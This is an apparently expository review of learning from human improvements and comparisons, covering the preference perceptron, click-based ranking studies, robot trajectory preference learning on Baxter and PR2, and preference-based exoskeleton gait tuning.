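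The faster algorithms record which directions in feature space the feedback has already covered, and take long steps in new directions and short steps in familiar ones. Cai and colleagues' algorithm never lengthens a step again after shortening it, so it has to shorten steps cautiously. Gupta and colleagues shorten steps much more aggressively, but undo the shortening in a direction once the weights have moved far enough along it. They show that the weights could otherwise stall before reaching their true values, even if the feedback kept pointing the right way.

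One of these algorithms, from *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026), is closely related to the preference perceptron. It adds up the same differences between returned and proposed answers, then multiplies the sum by a matrix that shrinks the directions that have already come up often. If the user's choices are optimal, the total regret grows like d × log T. Shivaswamy and Joachims tried a similar second-order perceptron in 2015. Their proof of logarithmic growth did not cover ordinary linear regret, but that regret also grew logarithmically in their simulations.

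### Do clicks really imply better rankings?

The theory is useful for web search only if the rankings inferred from clicks are usually improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with data from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer 10 questions each. Half the questions asked for information and half asked the students to find a particular page. The students often rephrased their queries, averaging 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question.

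The researchers inferred a better ranking by taking the results of the first query and putting everything the student had clicked on for that question at the top. Five other students judged each result's relevance. The researchers then scored both rankings by adding up the relevance of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions.

The inferred ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On the remaining 30% the two rankings scored the same, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. A learner can recognise and ignore those cases. Among the rest, roughly six out of seven inferred rankings were improvements.

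The study also tested whether this depends on the quality of the original ranking. About a third of the students got Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third got them with the first two swapped. The inferred rankings were still reliable. Shivaswamy and Joachims explain that a bad ranking makes good results harder to find but is also easier to improve.

This is good evidence for the basic premise, although it comes from a small group of students, and people other than the searchers scored the relevance. It is stronger evidence for the direction of the feedback than for the size of the improvement. No system learned from these clicks, and the researchers did not estimate α. They expect the balance between α and slack to depend on things like the user's motivation and the difficulty of the query.

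### Learning from simulated users

Shivaswamy and Joachims used simulated teachers in their learning experiments. One set used a public Yahoo! dataset of search results with relevance labels. The other used a million ratings from MovieLens, and the system had to recommend films to 3,020 simulated users.

When the feedback was strictly α-informative, regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the regret bound by ten, but the actual regret rose by much less, partly because the simulated users often improved the answer by more than α required.

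The researchers then had the simulated searcher follow the relevance labels, which no linear utility function fits exactly. The regret levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts. Surprisingly, it was slightly higher when the searcher looked through 25 results than when she looked through 10. Looking through more results doesn't always improve the feedback, because the labels contain errors and the five highest-labelled results in a longer list are more likely to have labels that are too high.

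On web search, the preference perceptron needed fewer than 100 rounds to match what a dueling bandit algorithm achieved after about 28,000, even though the researchers had chosen the bandit's settings with hindsight. The dueling bandit learns from judgements between two options that it has selected itself. It tries random changes to its weights and keeps those that win, while the perceptron adjusts its weights in the direction indicated by the user's improved ranking.

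The gap overstates the general advantage of supplied improvements over judgements. An algorithm that chose its candidates carefully, as APRIL does, would waste fewer questions than one that changes its weights at random. A reordered ranking also contains far more information than a yes or no. Users provide that information through clicks with no extra effort, but in other settings making an improvement can take work, and some later research tries to minimise the expert's effort.

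The perceptron also runs faster than a repeatedly retrained support vector machine, taking about 20 minutes on the web experiment instead of about 20 hours. It did about as well as the support vector machine on web search with strictly α-informative feedback, and better on films and with noisy feedback.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof relies on the system finding the answer with the highest score. This is easy for rankings, where the system only has to sort the documents, but no system can check every possible robot trajectory or every possible text. Small search errors have little effect. If the user's answer never outscores the proposal by more than a fixed amount ε, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² + 2ε per round instead of 4R², and the regret still shrinks at the same rate. Errors proportional to the scores are more serious because the scores can grow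 with the weights, and the bound on regret then levels off above zero. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli extended coactive learning to approximate search in 2014.

Linear utility is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be complicated. The bound for the preference perceptron depends on the magnitudes of the feature vectors and the true weight vector, but not on the number of features. Sakaue extends his second-order algorithm to infinitely many features using kernels, which are functions that compare two answers without listing their features. A missing feature or a poorly chosen kernel still causes permanent slack.

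In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) tried to handle all forms of feedback in the same way. They turn each piece of feedback, whether it is a better action, a comparison or an instruction such as "avoid doors", into a function that assigns a loss to every possible action. They then assume that the action with the lowest loss closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best one. Under some further assumptions, the total regret again grows like √T/α. But coactive feedback violates one of those assumptions. The general argument then gives only a useless bound that grows as fast as T, so they have to go back to the original linear proof. The original guarantee therefore depends heavily on linearity.

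The theory also assumes a single user whose weights never change. A search engine serves many people, and even one person may want different things on different days. The newer algorithms can cope with occasional contradictions. In Gupta and colleagues' version, if the user's answers violate the improvement condition by a total of C, the regret rises by at most a constant multiple of C, and the algorithm doesn't need C as an input. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) uses this result to bound the regret against the best actions when the user's own choices may fall short of them. This helps with occasional mistakes but not with a lasting change in taste, after which the user's new answers may keep contradicting the old weights and C can grow for as long as she keeps answering.

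The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that users can always find some improvement. If the user in the three-option example never looks past A, she returns A, the weights stay at zero, and the system shows A again, losing three points in every round. The theorem still holds, but the slack accounts for the whole loss, so the bound is no help. The learner cannot distinguish this user from one who is already seeing her favourite option.

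A user may also notice a better answer but not bother to supply it. Schmittle and colleagues used simulated teachers to train a small robot car to drive through houses. The teachers corrected the car only when its choice was worse than the best one by more than a set amount. In two of the three houses, the car stopped improving while its loss was still well above zero, which the researchers attribute to the teachers tolerating too large a gap.

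## Teaching Baxter and PR2 by small improvements

A robot at a grocery checkout can move a carton of eggs along many paths without hitting anything, but customers would dislike most of them. People want eggs kept upright and close to the counter, knives kept away from anyone nearby, and heavy items moved around fragile ones instead of over them. Programmers can't easily list these preferences in advance because they depend on what the robot is holding, what is around it and who is watching.

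*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) used coactive learning to teach these preferences to Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, on 16 checkout tasks. *Beyond Geometric Path Planning* (Jain, Sharma and Saxena) added 35 household tasks, such as pouring water or carrying a bowl past a laptop, for PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. The later journal article by Jain and colleagues combines the two. In all three papers, the robot already holds the object and only has to learn how to move it.

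### Three ways to improve a motion

For each task, the robot generates a set of candidate trajectories, ranks them by its current estimate of the user's utility function and proposes the top one. The user watches it in a simulator first, because early proposals can be very unsuitable for use near people. If she doesn't like it, she can improve it in one of three ways.

In re-ranking, the user watches the candidate trajectories in order on a touch screen and clicks on the first one that is better than the top-ranked one. In the second method, zero-G, she corrects the real arm by hand. When she holds Baxter's wrist, the motors cancel the arm's weight, so she can easily move the arm to a better position at one waypoint (a single moment of the trajectory). PR2 has no such mode, so its users correct the waypoint by dragging it on a computer screen.

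Re-ranking is closer to a pairwise comparison than to a supplied improvement, since the robot made both trajectories. The learning algorithm treats all three kinds of feedback alike, but they are useful in different situations. If every candidate tips the bowl and the least bad one is already on top, the user has no better trajectory to click. She can instead move a waypoint to show the robot a motion it didn't generate. Waypoint corrections also help at the start, and when the top trajectory is fine apart from one small mistake.

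### Describing a motion in numbers

The score of a trajectory y in a scene x is a weighted sum of features, as in the earlier examples, but it has two parts:

s(x, y) = w_O · φ_O(x, y) + w_E · φ_E(x, y)

The first part covers the relation between the carried object and the objects it passes. Each object has a list of yes-or-no properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop is fragile and electronic, and a glass table is only fragile. When the carried object comes close to another object or passes above it, the robot measures the distance between them along each of three axes and checks whether the other object lies directly below. Each pair of properties has a separate weight for each of these four measurements, so six properties would give 36 pairs and 144 weights.

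This lets the robot apply what it learns to new objects. If a user moves a cup of water away from a laptop, the robot adjusts its weights for carrying liquids near electronic things, and then also keeps a bowl of soup away from a phone. But the laptop is fragile too, so the robot makes the same adjustment for liquids near fragile things. It then tends to avoid carrying water over a glass table, even though water doesn't harm glass, until other feedback teaches it to distinguish fragile things from electronic ones.

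The second part has 75 features that describe the motion itself:

- 27 describe the posture of the arm, using the positions of the wrist and elbow relative to the shoulder. They let the robot recognise contorted poses, which may look harmless but leave the arm badly placed for whatever comes next.
- 28 describe how far the carried object tilts and how much it shakes. To measure shaking, the algorithm splits the movement into slow and fast oscillations.
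- 20 describe the object's distance from the surfaces around it, the table and the goal.

The algorithm computes most of these separately for the first, middle and last third of the trajectory. A bottle should stay upright on the way to the cup and then tilt, and a single number for the whole motion could not capture both.

### The trajectory preference perceptron

A robot cannot score every possible trajectory, so Jain and his co-workers score only a sample. They generate it with a rapidly-exploring random tree, a standard planning method that randomly grows branches of collision-free movement until one reaches the goal. This planner tends to return many similar paths. To get more variety, they add imaginary obstacles to the scene, some on the waypoints of paths already found.

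The learning rule, called the trajectory preference perceptron, applies the preference perceptron from the previous section to both sets of weights.

Suppose the robot proposes to carry the eggs 30 cm above the counter and the user clicks on a trajectory that stays at 10 cm. The weight on height falls, so lower trajectories will rank higher next time. If the arm's elbow also sticks out further in the trajectory she chose, the robot gives more weight to that position, although she may not have noticed the elbow. Later feedback can correct this only if it includes trajectories in which height and elbow position don't change together.

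The regret guarantee carries over with one complication. The proof requires the robot's proposal to score at least as high as the user's answer under the current weights. This is always true of re-ranking, where the user picks a trajectory from lower down the robot's list. But a waypoint correction can produce a trajectory that was never in the sample, and it might score higher than the proposal. As the previous section explained, a small error of this kind has little effect.

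### How well the robots ranked motions

To measure progress, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The learning algorithm never saw these ratings. The researchers used them to compute a measure from web search called nDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. If lᵢ is the rating of the trajectory in position i,

DCG@k = Σ lᵢ / log₂(i + 1), with the sum over positions 1 to k

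nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ranking)

With k = 1, nDCG is the rating of the top-ranked trajectory divided by the best rating available. If a robot ranks three trajectories with ratings of 3, 5 and 4 in that order, its nDCG@1 is 3/5, or 0.60, while its nDCG@3 is 0.90. nDCG@1 suits a robot that acts alone and always executes its top choice, while nDCG@3 suits one whose supervisor picks from a short list.

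The table gives the average nDCG@1 over 20 rounds of feedback, starting with no training.

| Method | Grocery tasks (Baxter) | Household tasks (PR2) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each improvement as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The lowest rating is 1, so a trajectory with that rating still scores 0.20 when the best available one is rated 5. In that case, 0.89 corresponds to a rating of about 4.5 and 0.45 to about 2.3. The averages also include the early rounds, when the perceptron had learned little.

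The third method in the table is an online version of maximum margin planning, which is trained to make the user's trajectory score higher than all others by a margin. It retrains on all past feedback after every round and treats each improvement as the best trajectory, so the examples contradict one another as they accumulate. The researchers tuned its main setting in hindsight, but it still scored only 0.36 against the perceptron's 0.78 on tasks with a person nearby. It did well on household tasks where only the carried object mattered, scoring 0.83 against 0.93.

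This method differs from the perceptron in both its training procedure and how it interprets feedback. A cleaner test would have trained the same support vector machine on the same feedback, but treated that feedback as comparisons. Shivaswamy and Joachims found that the perceptron beat a support vector machine trained on comparisons in web search with noisy feedback, so the training procedure may account for part of the gap here too.

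Jain and colleagues also tested each group of features alone on the grocery tasks. The features for tilting and shaking reached 0.86, arm posture 0.80, object properties 0.76, and distances from surfaces 0.75. So the object properties added little here. They should matter more when a robot moves on to new objects, and robots with earlier training on similar tasks did start out better on new ones, although untrained robots caught up with enough feedback. The pretrained robots had more trouble when both the object and the surroundings were new than when only one of them was.

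### Weaker feedback and expert labels

The coactive theory predicts that learning slows down when each improvement closes less of the gap to the best answer. Jain, Sharma and Saxena tested this with three versions of re-ranking. In the first, the user clicks the first trajectory that beats the top-ranked one. In the second, she watches the top five and picks the best. In the third, she picks the best of five random trajectories, which imitates a robot that can't search well for high-scoring ones. The first two versions needed fewer rounds than the third to reach a given quality. In the third, the robot was still improving slowly after 30 rounds.

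The researchers also compared the perceptron with a ranking algorithm trained on the experts' ratings from other tasks. On a new task, the ranking algorithm started out ahead, but the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback. The comparison favours the perceptron in one respect, because the ranking algorithm made a single prediction for each new task and then stopped learning. The result shows that a few improvements on the task at hand can be more useful than many ratings from other tasks, but not that an improvement is more informative than a rating on the same task.

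### Seven students teach the robots

In the user study, five undergraduates trained Baxter and two trained PR2. Each user worked through ten tasks of increasing difficulty, giving feedback on each task until satisfied with the top-ranked trajectory. They then rated their own results and those of the other users from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages per task for Baxter, with the minutes per piece of feedback calculated from the other columns.

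| User | Re-rankings | Hand corrections | Minutes | Minutes per piece of feedback | Rating of own results | Rating of others' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

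A typical task needed about three re-rankings and two hand corrections and took 5.5 minutes, or about one minute per piece of feedback. That minute includes watching the proposed trajectories, which may well take longer than clicking on one or moving the arm. The researchers expected that showing the top trajectories side by side instead of one after another would save time.

The researchers conjecture from the counts that re-ranking is easier than moving the arm. This is plausible, but three against two is weak evidence, and nobody timed the two methods separately. Users relied more on hand corrections as the tasks got harder, presumably because the robot's own candidates were no longer good enough. Correcting waypoints on a screen was the hardest method. It required experience with the software, which is why only two people trained PR2 and why the researchers reported no training times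 for it.

The ratings are less favorable than the ranking results. User 4 stopped when satisfied but then rated the results 3.0 out of 5 on average, so users may sometimes have stopped because they were tired of the task. Jain and colleagues report that people's ratings of their own results differed from their ratings of others' results by 0.6 on average, and conclude that preferences varied slightly between users. But that figure ignores the direction of the difference. Users 1 and 4 preferred the trajectories that others had taught. If the robot had learned each person's individual taste, most people should have liked their own results best, but on average they rated them only about 0.2 points higher.

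Users 4 and 5 also gave low ratings to the algorithm trained on the experts' labels, possibly because they disagreed with the experts. Such disagreement would also be a problem for the nDCG results, which measure agreement with the same kind of expert ratings.

### Hand-made features and a fully known scene

In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, the reviewers raised most of the obvious objections. One noted that the features took great manual effort to design and that the method assumed the robot knew its surroundings perfectly. Another found the choice of features somewhat arbitrary. The version they read had a user study with only two people. The researchers replied that they had since run a larger study on Baxter, with the same features they had designed for PR2. This was a fair answer to the worry that the features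 suited only one robot, but a weaker one to the worry about sample size, as the larger study had five people.

The researchers assumed that the robot had correct information about every object's position and whether it was fragile, hot or electronic, so that they could study imperfect feedback without also having to deal with imperfect vision. In a real shop, a robot that mistakes a glass jar for a plastic one would misapply people's preferences even if it had learned them perfectly.

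Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, later measured how much missing features hurt a coactive learner. Simulated people taught a real robot arm with one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the coactive learner had all the relevant features, it did as well as or better than their neural network, which needs no features. When it had only the distance to the goal, it treated every correction as information about the goal, even when the person was trying to keep a cup upright, and it did clearly worse than the network on two of three tasks. With no relevant features, it did clearly worse on all three.

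### Are improvements easier to give than demonstrations?

Jain and his co-workers argue that people can give improvements more easily than near-optimal demonstrations. Their study can't test this, because nobody taught the robots by full demonstration. Maximum margin planning did poorly, but it was trained on the same small improvements as the perceptron and wrongly treated them as optimal, so its score of 0.45 doesn't show how well it would have done with real demonstrations.

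A single improvement is probably easier than a demonstration. To correct the arm by hand, the user poses it once, while a demonstration requires her to guide all seven joints smoothly from start to finish. But teaching a task took between five and six improvements. If the same student could have guided Baxter through the whole motion in a minute and achieved an equally good result in three tries, demonstrating would have been quicker. To settle this, researchers would need to have the same people teach the same tasks with both methods, then compare the time, effort and final trajectories.

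Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues had 34 people teach a robot by hand, either by guiding it through an entire motion or by showing it a few separate poses to connect. They found that the two approaches complement each other. Showing separate poses is much like correcting waypoints, except that the teacher provides the whole sequence and intends the poses to be good.

The user study by Mehta and Losey comes closer to making the missing comparison. Fifteen people taught a Franka arm with four learning methods, giving six pieces of feedback for each. Two methods learned from demonstrations and optional corrections, and a third learned from demonstrations and rankings. The researchers' own method learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The mixed feedback led to better learning, but people didn't rate it as significantly easier to give. With so few participants, the study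 could have missed a modest difference.

In the two methods that allowed corrections, participants could have corrected part of the motion, but they kept demonstrating all of it because the robot was still far from doing what they wanted after the first two demonstrations. Baxter's users didn't have this problem. The planner already produced trajectories that reached the goal without hitting anything, so they only had to teach the robot how they wanted it to move. Small improvements are convenient when the robot starts with a reasonable attempt, but otherwise a person may find it easier to show the whole task.

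### Later robots

Jain soon took a less favourable view of coactive feedback, which *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) describes as time-consuming to collect and hard to scale to many environments. The team instead put online 2,500 short videos of a simulated PR2 in 122 bedrooms and living rooms, and asked people to mark parts of each video as good, bad or neutral. Given a better and a worse trajectory, their model ranked them in the wrong order 27% of the time in bedrooms and 17% in living rooms, compared with 33% and 34% for the trajectory preference perceptron. However, the perceptron had trained on fewer environments and with features designed for moving objects with an arm, so the type of feedback may not explain the difference. A simple hand-written rule that counted how often the robot disturbed someone also made fewer errors than the perceptron.

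Other researchers have kept the improvements but looked for clearer ways to express them. When a person drags the robot's arm away from a laptop, she also changes the arm's posture, lengthens its path and moves it away from the edge of the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let her move the laptop instead, while the robot repeats the same motion. Because only the laptop has moved, its position must be why she now finds the motion acceptable. In one test, a cup stood next to the laptop but only the laptop mattered. One model learned this from edits of the scene, but none learned it from corrections of the arm. The researchers made all the edits themselves, and they still entered by hand which objects were open, fragile or hot, much as Jain and his co-workers had done 13 years earlier.

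People can also use words to specify what they want to change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, mentioned earlier, most users preferred spoken improvements to pairwise comparisons because they found them quicker and more adaptable. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people corrected a Franka arm in words, and the robot updated its reward function after each correction. But the participants saw a target trajectory next to the robot's own, so they described the difference between the two and didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted.

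Researchers have also studied how robots can learn from people pushing on a moving arm. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) is the largest recent test of the idea that such a correction is better than the motion it replaces, but not necessarily optimal. It uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a Kinova arm during pick-and-place tasks. Wang inferred the person's goal far more accurately by comparing the corrected and planned motions moment by moment than by comparing them as wholes. Wang also used the timing of each correction, assuming that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in. This helped to predict when someone would intervene.

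The models had access to the true goals during training, though, and no robot has yet acted on what they learned. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), which describes how the corrections were collected, reports that researchers told participants the robot was learning from them in real time, but it actually followed a fixed plan and did not improve.

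## Tuning an exoskeleton's walk with comparisons and suggested changes

Someone teaching Baxter could move its arm to a better position, but the wearer of a walking exoskeleton, a motorised frame around the legs and hips, can't correct its walk this way because the frame moves her. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and lets people with paralysed legs walk without crutches. They can feel whether a walk is comfortable, but they can't demonstrate a better one. An able-bodied person could demonstrate her own walk, but that wouldn't show what feels comfortable when the exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs.

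Engineers had no physical measure of comfort to optimise. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded how much energy wearers used, which researchers try to reduce with many other exoskeletons. The readings didn't show which walks wearers preferred, because the Atalante exoskeleton does the walking and the wearer needn't make any effort. The researchers therefore asked wearers which of two walks felt better.

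The learner chooses from a library of gaits (walking patterns) that engineers computed in advance to keep the exoskeleton stable. As with Baxter's planner, the first attempts are already reasonable.

### Modelling comfort with a Gaussian process

A gait is a short list of numbers, such as step length and step duration. The hidden reward function f(a) is the wearer's comfort in gait a. CoSpar, the algorithm from 2019, models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can represent comfort peaking between the extremes. A weighted sum of the numbers would be a poor model because it would always favour either the longest or the shortest possible step.

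The main assumption is that similar gaits feel similar. Before any feedback, the correlation between the comfort of gaits a and a′ is

exp(−‖a − a′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly comfort can change. If step length is the only parameter and ℓ is 3 cm, the correlation is 0.95 for steps that differ by 1 cm and 0.004 for steps that differ by 10 cm. An answer about a 14 cm step therefore changes the estimate for a 13 cm step a lot and the estimate for an 8 cm step only a little.

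The model also has to allow for mistaken answers. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, use the formula

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b)) / c))

which is the Boltzmann model for two options, with β = 1/c. Bayes' rule combines the answers with the initial assumption of smoothness. The result is an estimate of comfort for each gait and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

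The algorithm picks the next gait by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one comfort function at random from this distribution and selects the gait that would be best if that function were correct. After two or three answers, the draws still differ greatly, so the wearer tries a wide variety of gaits. As the answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and the trials concentrate on the gaits she seems to like.

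After each walk, the wearer says whether she preferred it to the previous one, or that she has no preference. In APRIL, people compared each new attempt with the best one so far, but Tucker and her co-workers found that exoskeleton wearers had trouble remembering more than two walks at once.

### Recording a suggestion as a comparison

The wearer can also suggest a change, as in coactive learning. In the 2019 trial, step lengths ranged from 8 to 18 cm. The wearer could ask for a longer or shorter step, which meant a change of 2 cm, or a slightly longer or slightly shorter one, which meant 1 cm.

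Suppose she has just walked with 14 cm steps and asks for longer ones. The algorithm adds "16 cm beats 14 cm" to its data, as if she had tried both. This raises the estimated comfort of 16 cm steps, and also of 15 and 17 cm steps, because similar gaits are correlated.

The suggestion contains more information than the algorithm records. With six parameters, two directions and two sizes of change, she could make 24 different suggestions, so her choice could convey up to 4.6 bits. The algorithm records only that one gait is better than another. It doesn't use the fact that she mentioned step length rather than, say, the sway of her hips.

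The wearer's suggestions can be wrong because she has never felt the gait she suggests. Tucker (2023), in *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, gives the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. A false suggestion raises the model's estimate of the gait, so the algorithm is more likely to try it soon, which gives the wearer a chance to correct the mistake. But the correction may be only partial. If she suggests 16 cm over 14 cm, then tries 16 cm and finds it worse, the data contain both "16 beats 14" and "14 beats 16". With equal weights, the two records pull the model towards treating the gaits as equally comfortable, even though she preferred 14 cm once she had felt both.

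Giving suggestions less weight than comparisons reduces this problem. CoSpar has a setting for this, but the formula in the 2020 paper uses the same noise level c for both. In her thesis, Tucker recommends assuming more noise in suggestions.

### Six parameters, one line at a time

CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait in the library after each answer. With ten values for each parameter, the library has 100 gaits for two parameters and a million for six. The calculation uses a matrix with one row and one column for each gait, so six parameters would require a trillion entries. In the researchers' tests, CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five or more.

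LineCoSpar, the 2020 version, considers only a few gaits at a time:

1. Take the gait with the highest estimated comfort and draw a line through it in a random direction.
2. Pick evenly spaced gaits along the line, and add every gait that the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. Update the estimates for these gaits only, and choose the next one by Thompson sampling.
4. Record her comparison and any suggestion, then draw a new line.

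Moving along a line usually changes all six parameters together, for example by making the steps longer, slower and narrower. With ten gaits on each line, the algorithm considers at most 68 gaits by the thirtieth trial, however many parameters there are. The method works best when a few combinations of parameters account for most of the differences in comfort, as when people who like short steps also like quick ones.

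### Simulated wearers

The researchers tested CoSpar on 100 randomly generated comfort functions with two parameters, running 150 trials on each. Suggestions improved the results in every version tested. In the slowest version, the simulated wearer compared two new gaits with each other but never with earlier ones, so every two trials produced only one comparison.

Tucker and colleagues then tested LineCoSpar on 100 random functions with six parameters, using the same ranges as on the exoskeleton. It was choosing good gaits after about 20 trials with suggestions, and took longer without them. But the simulation accepted a suggestion only if the suggested gait really was better, so the test shows how much correct suggestions help. Real suggestions may help less because some are wrong, or more because people can name what bothers them most, while the simulation picked a parameter at random.

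A separate test added errors to the comparisons. On a standard six-parameter test function whose best value is about 3.3, LineCoSpar performed well with noise levels up to 0.5 and got worse above that. At a noise level of 0.5, the simulated wearer picks the better of two gaits 88% of the time if they differ by one point, and 73% of the time if they differ by half a point.

### Six people and 30 gaits each

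In the 2019 trial, three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits that differed only in step length. They then walked with three more step lengths, which the model rated best, average and worst. All three ranked these in the order the model predicted, without knowing its ratings.

In the harder 2020 trial, six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. The gaits varied in step length, duration, width and height, and in two pelvis angles. The researchers chose these parameters partly because people can understand them well enough to suggest changes. The volunteers controlled when each walk started and stopped, and could repeat a gait before answering. The researchers then had them compare the gait that the model rated highest with four random ones, without telling them that the learning had ended.

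The table's last two columns show how well two physical measures predicted each person's choices. One favours dynamic walking, in which the body tips forward into the next step, and the other favours static walking, in which the body's weight stays over the feet.

| User | Height | Best step length | Best step duration | Wins against random gaits | Predicted by dynamic measure | Predicted by static measure |
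|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 m | 8.4 cm | 0.94 s | 3 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.67 m | 13.6 cm | 1.04 s | 4 of 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.64 m | 13.7 cm | 0.92 s | 4 of 4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 1.80 m | 12.7 cm | 0.99 s | 1 of 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.63 m | 16.1 cm | 1.05 s | 4 of 4 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 | 1.66 m | 17.7 cm | 1.11 s | 4 of 4 | 37.5% | 75% |

The learned gaits won 20 of 24 comparisons against random gaits. If people had been guessing, a result this good would occur less than once in a thousand trials, so the algorithm clearly learned something about what they liked. But random gaits are easy to beat. A gait better than 84% of the library has an even chance of winning all four comparisons, so four wins don't show that the algorithm found the best gait or one close to it, and it evidently failed to do so for user 4.

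Users differed enough to justify asking each person. The best step lengths cover almost the whole permitted range, and the tallest person got the shortest step. The gaits found for users 1 and 6 were so near the limits that these users might have preferred gaits outside them. The researchers also fitted a broader formula for stability to five users at a time and tested it on the sixth. It correctly predicted between 62.5% and 100% of each user's choices, except for user 5, where it was right only 12.5% of the time, so a gait designed to suit the other five would have been nearly the opposite of what user 5 wanted.

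Neither trial included a group that gave just comparisons, so the evidence that suggestions speed up learning comes only from simulations. The researchers didn't report how often wearers disliked a gait they had asked for, although the trial records might include this for suggested gaits that the algorithm went on to try.

### Trials with paralysed users

Comparisons can't show that both gaits are bad. In *ROIAL* (2020), the same research group added ratings so that the learner could avoid gaits that felt unsafe or very uncomfortable. Three able-bodied people each tried 40 gaits and rated them "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". The model learned from less than 2% of the 1,750 available gaits, and its predictions were mostly within one category of the actual rating. Li (2026), in *User-aligned and Robust Bipedal Locomotion*, cautions that the ratings were very noisy and may depend on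 a person's experience and on the order of the gaits.

Tucker's thesis describes a trial that combined ratings, comparisons and suggestions to tune an exoskeleton's walk for two people with complete motor paraplegia. The researchers varied step length, steps per minute and how far forward the body's weight was. On the first day, each person tried 15 gaits while ROIAL built a rough map of their preferences. On the second day, LineCoSpar searched for the best gait, taking 15 trials for one person and 25 for the other. The two maps looked similar, but the final gaits differed: one had 11 cm steps at 74 steps per minute, and the other had 13 cm steps at 80. Each person then tried their final gait once more without knowing what it was, and both rated it "good".

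This shows the procedure is feasible for the people Atalante is meant for, but gives little evidence of how well it works. Each person gave a single rating, with no other gait for comparison, and the sessions had ended only when the operator thought the gait was good enough. One of the two had already spent over 300 hours in the exoskeleton. Results from able-bodied wearers aren't a substitute, because people with paraplegia may judge a walk quite differently, especially if they have little feeling in their legs.

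The group also used the method to tune how Atalante turns, with one able-bodied wearer. After 100 trials, an expert operator found the result comparable to settings that had taken about two months to tune by hand. Tucker describes the two sets of settings as very close except for the position of the body's weight, but the listed step heights also differ (5 cm and zero).

### Comparisons without suggestions

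Wearers can suggest changes only to parameters they can describe. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a hip exoskeleton whose six parameters set the timing and strength of the motors' push during each step. Few people could say they want the push to peak slightly later, so the researchers used only comparisons. Five able-bodied people, all familiar with the device, compared 20 pairs of settings at each walking speed. They then preferred the learned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time, but less often when the two were similar.

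A search over six parameters can therefore succeed without suggestions. Whether it is as efficient as a search with them is unclear, because each comparison involved two new settings and the devices differ too much to compare the results directly. The hip exoskeleton also assists people walking by themselves, so energy use is a meaningful measure here. The few people tested on the treadmill used about 9 to 13% less energy with the tuned assistance than without the device.

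Another way to reduce the number of trials is to reuse answers from other conditions. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, added walking speed or the weight being lifted as an input to the Gaussian process, so that answers at one speed also inform the estimates at nearby speeds. They tested this on data from nine healthy adults using ankle or elbow exoskeletons. Separate models would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match the shared model's accuracy with five. In simulations, sharing did harm when preferences changed abruptly between conditions. The researchers analysed answers they had already collected, and have yet to show that the method helps while someone is wearing the device.

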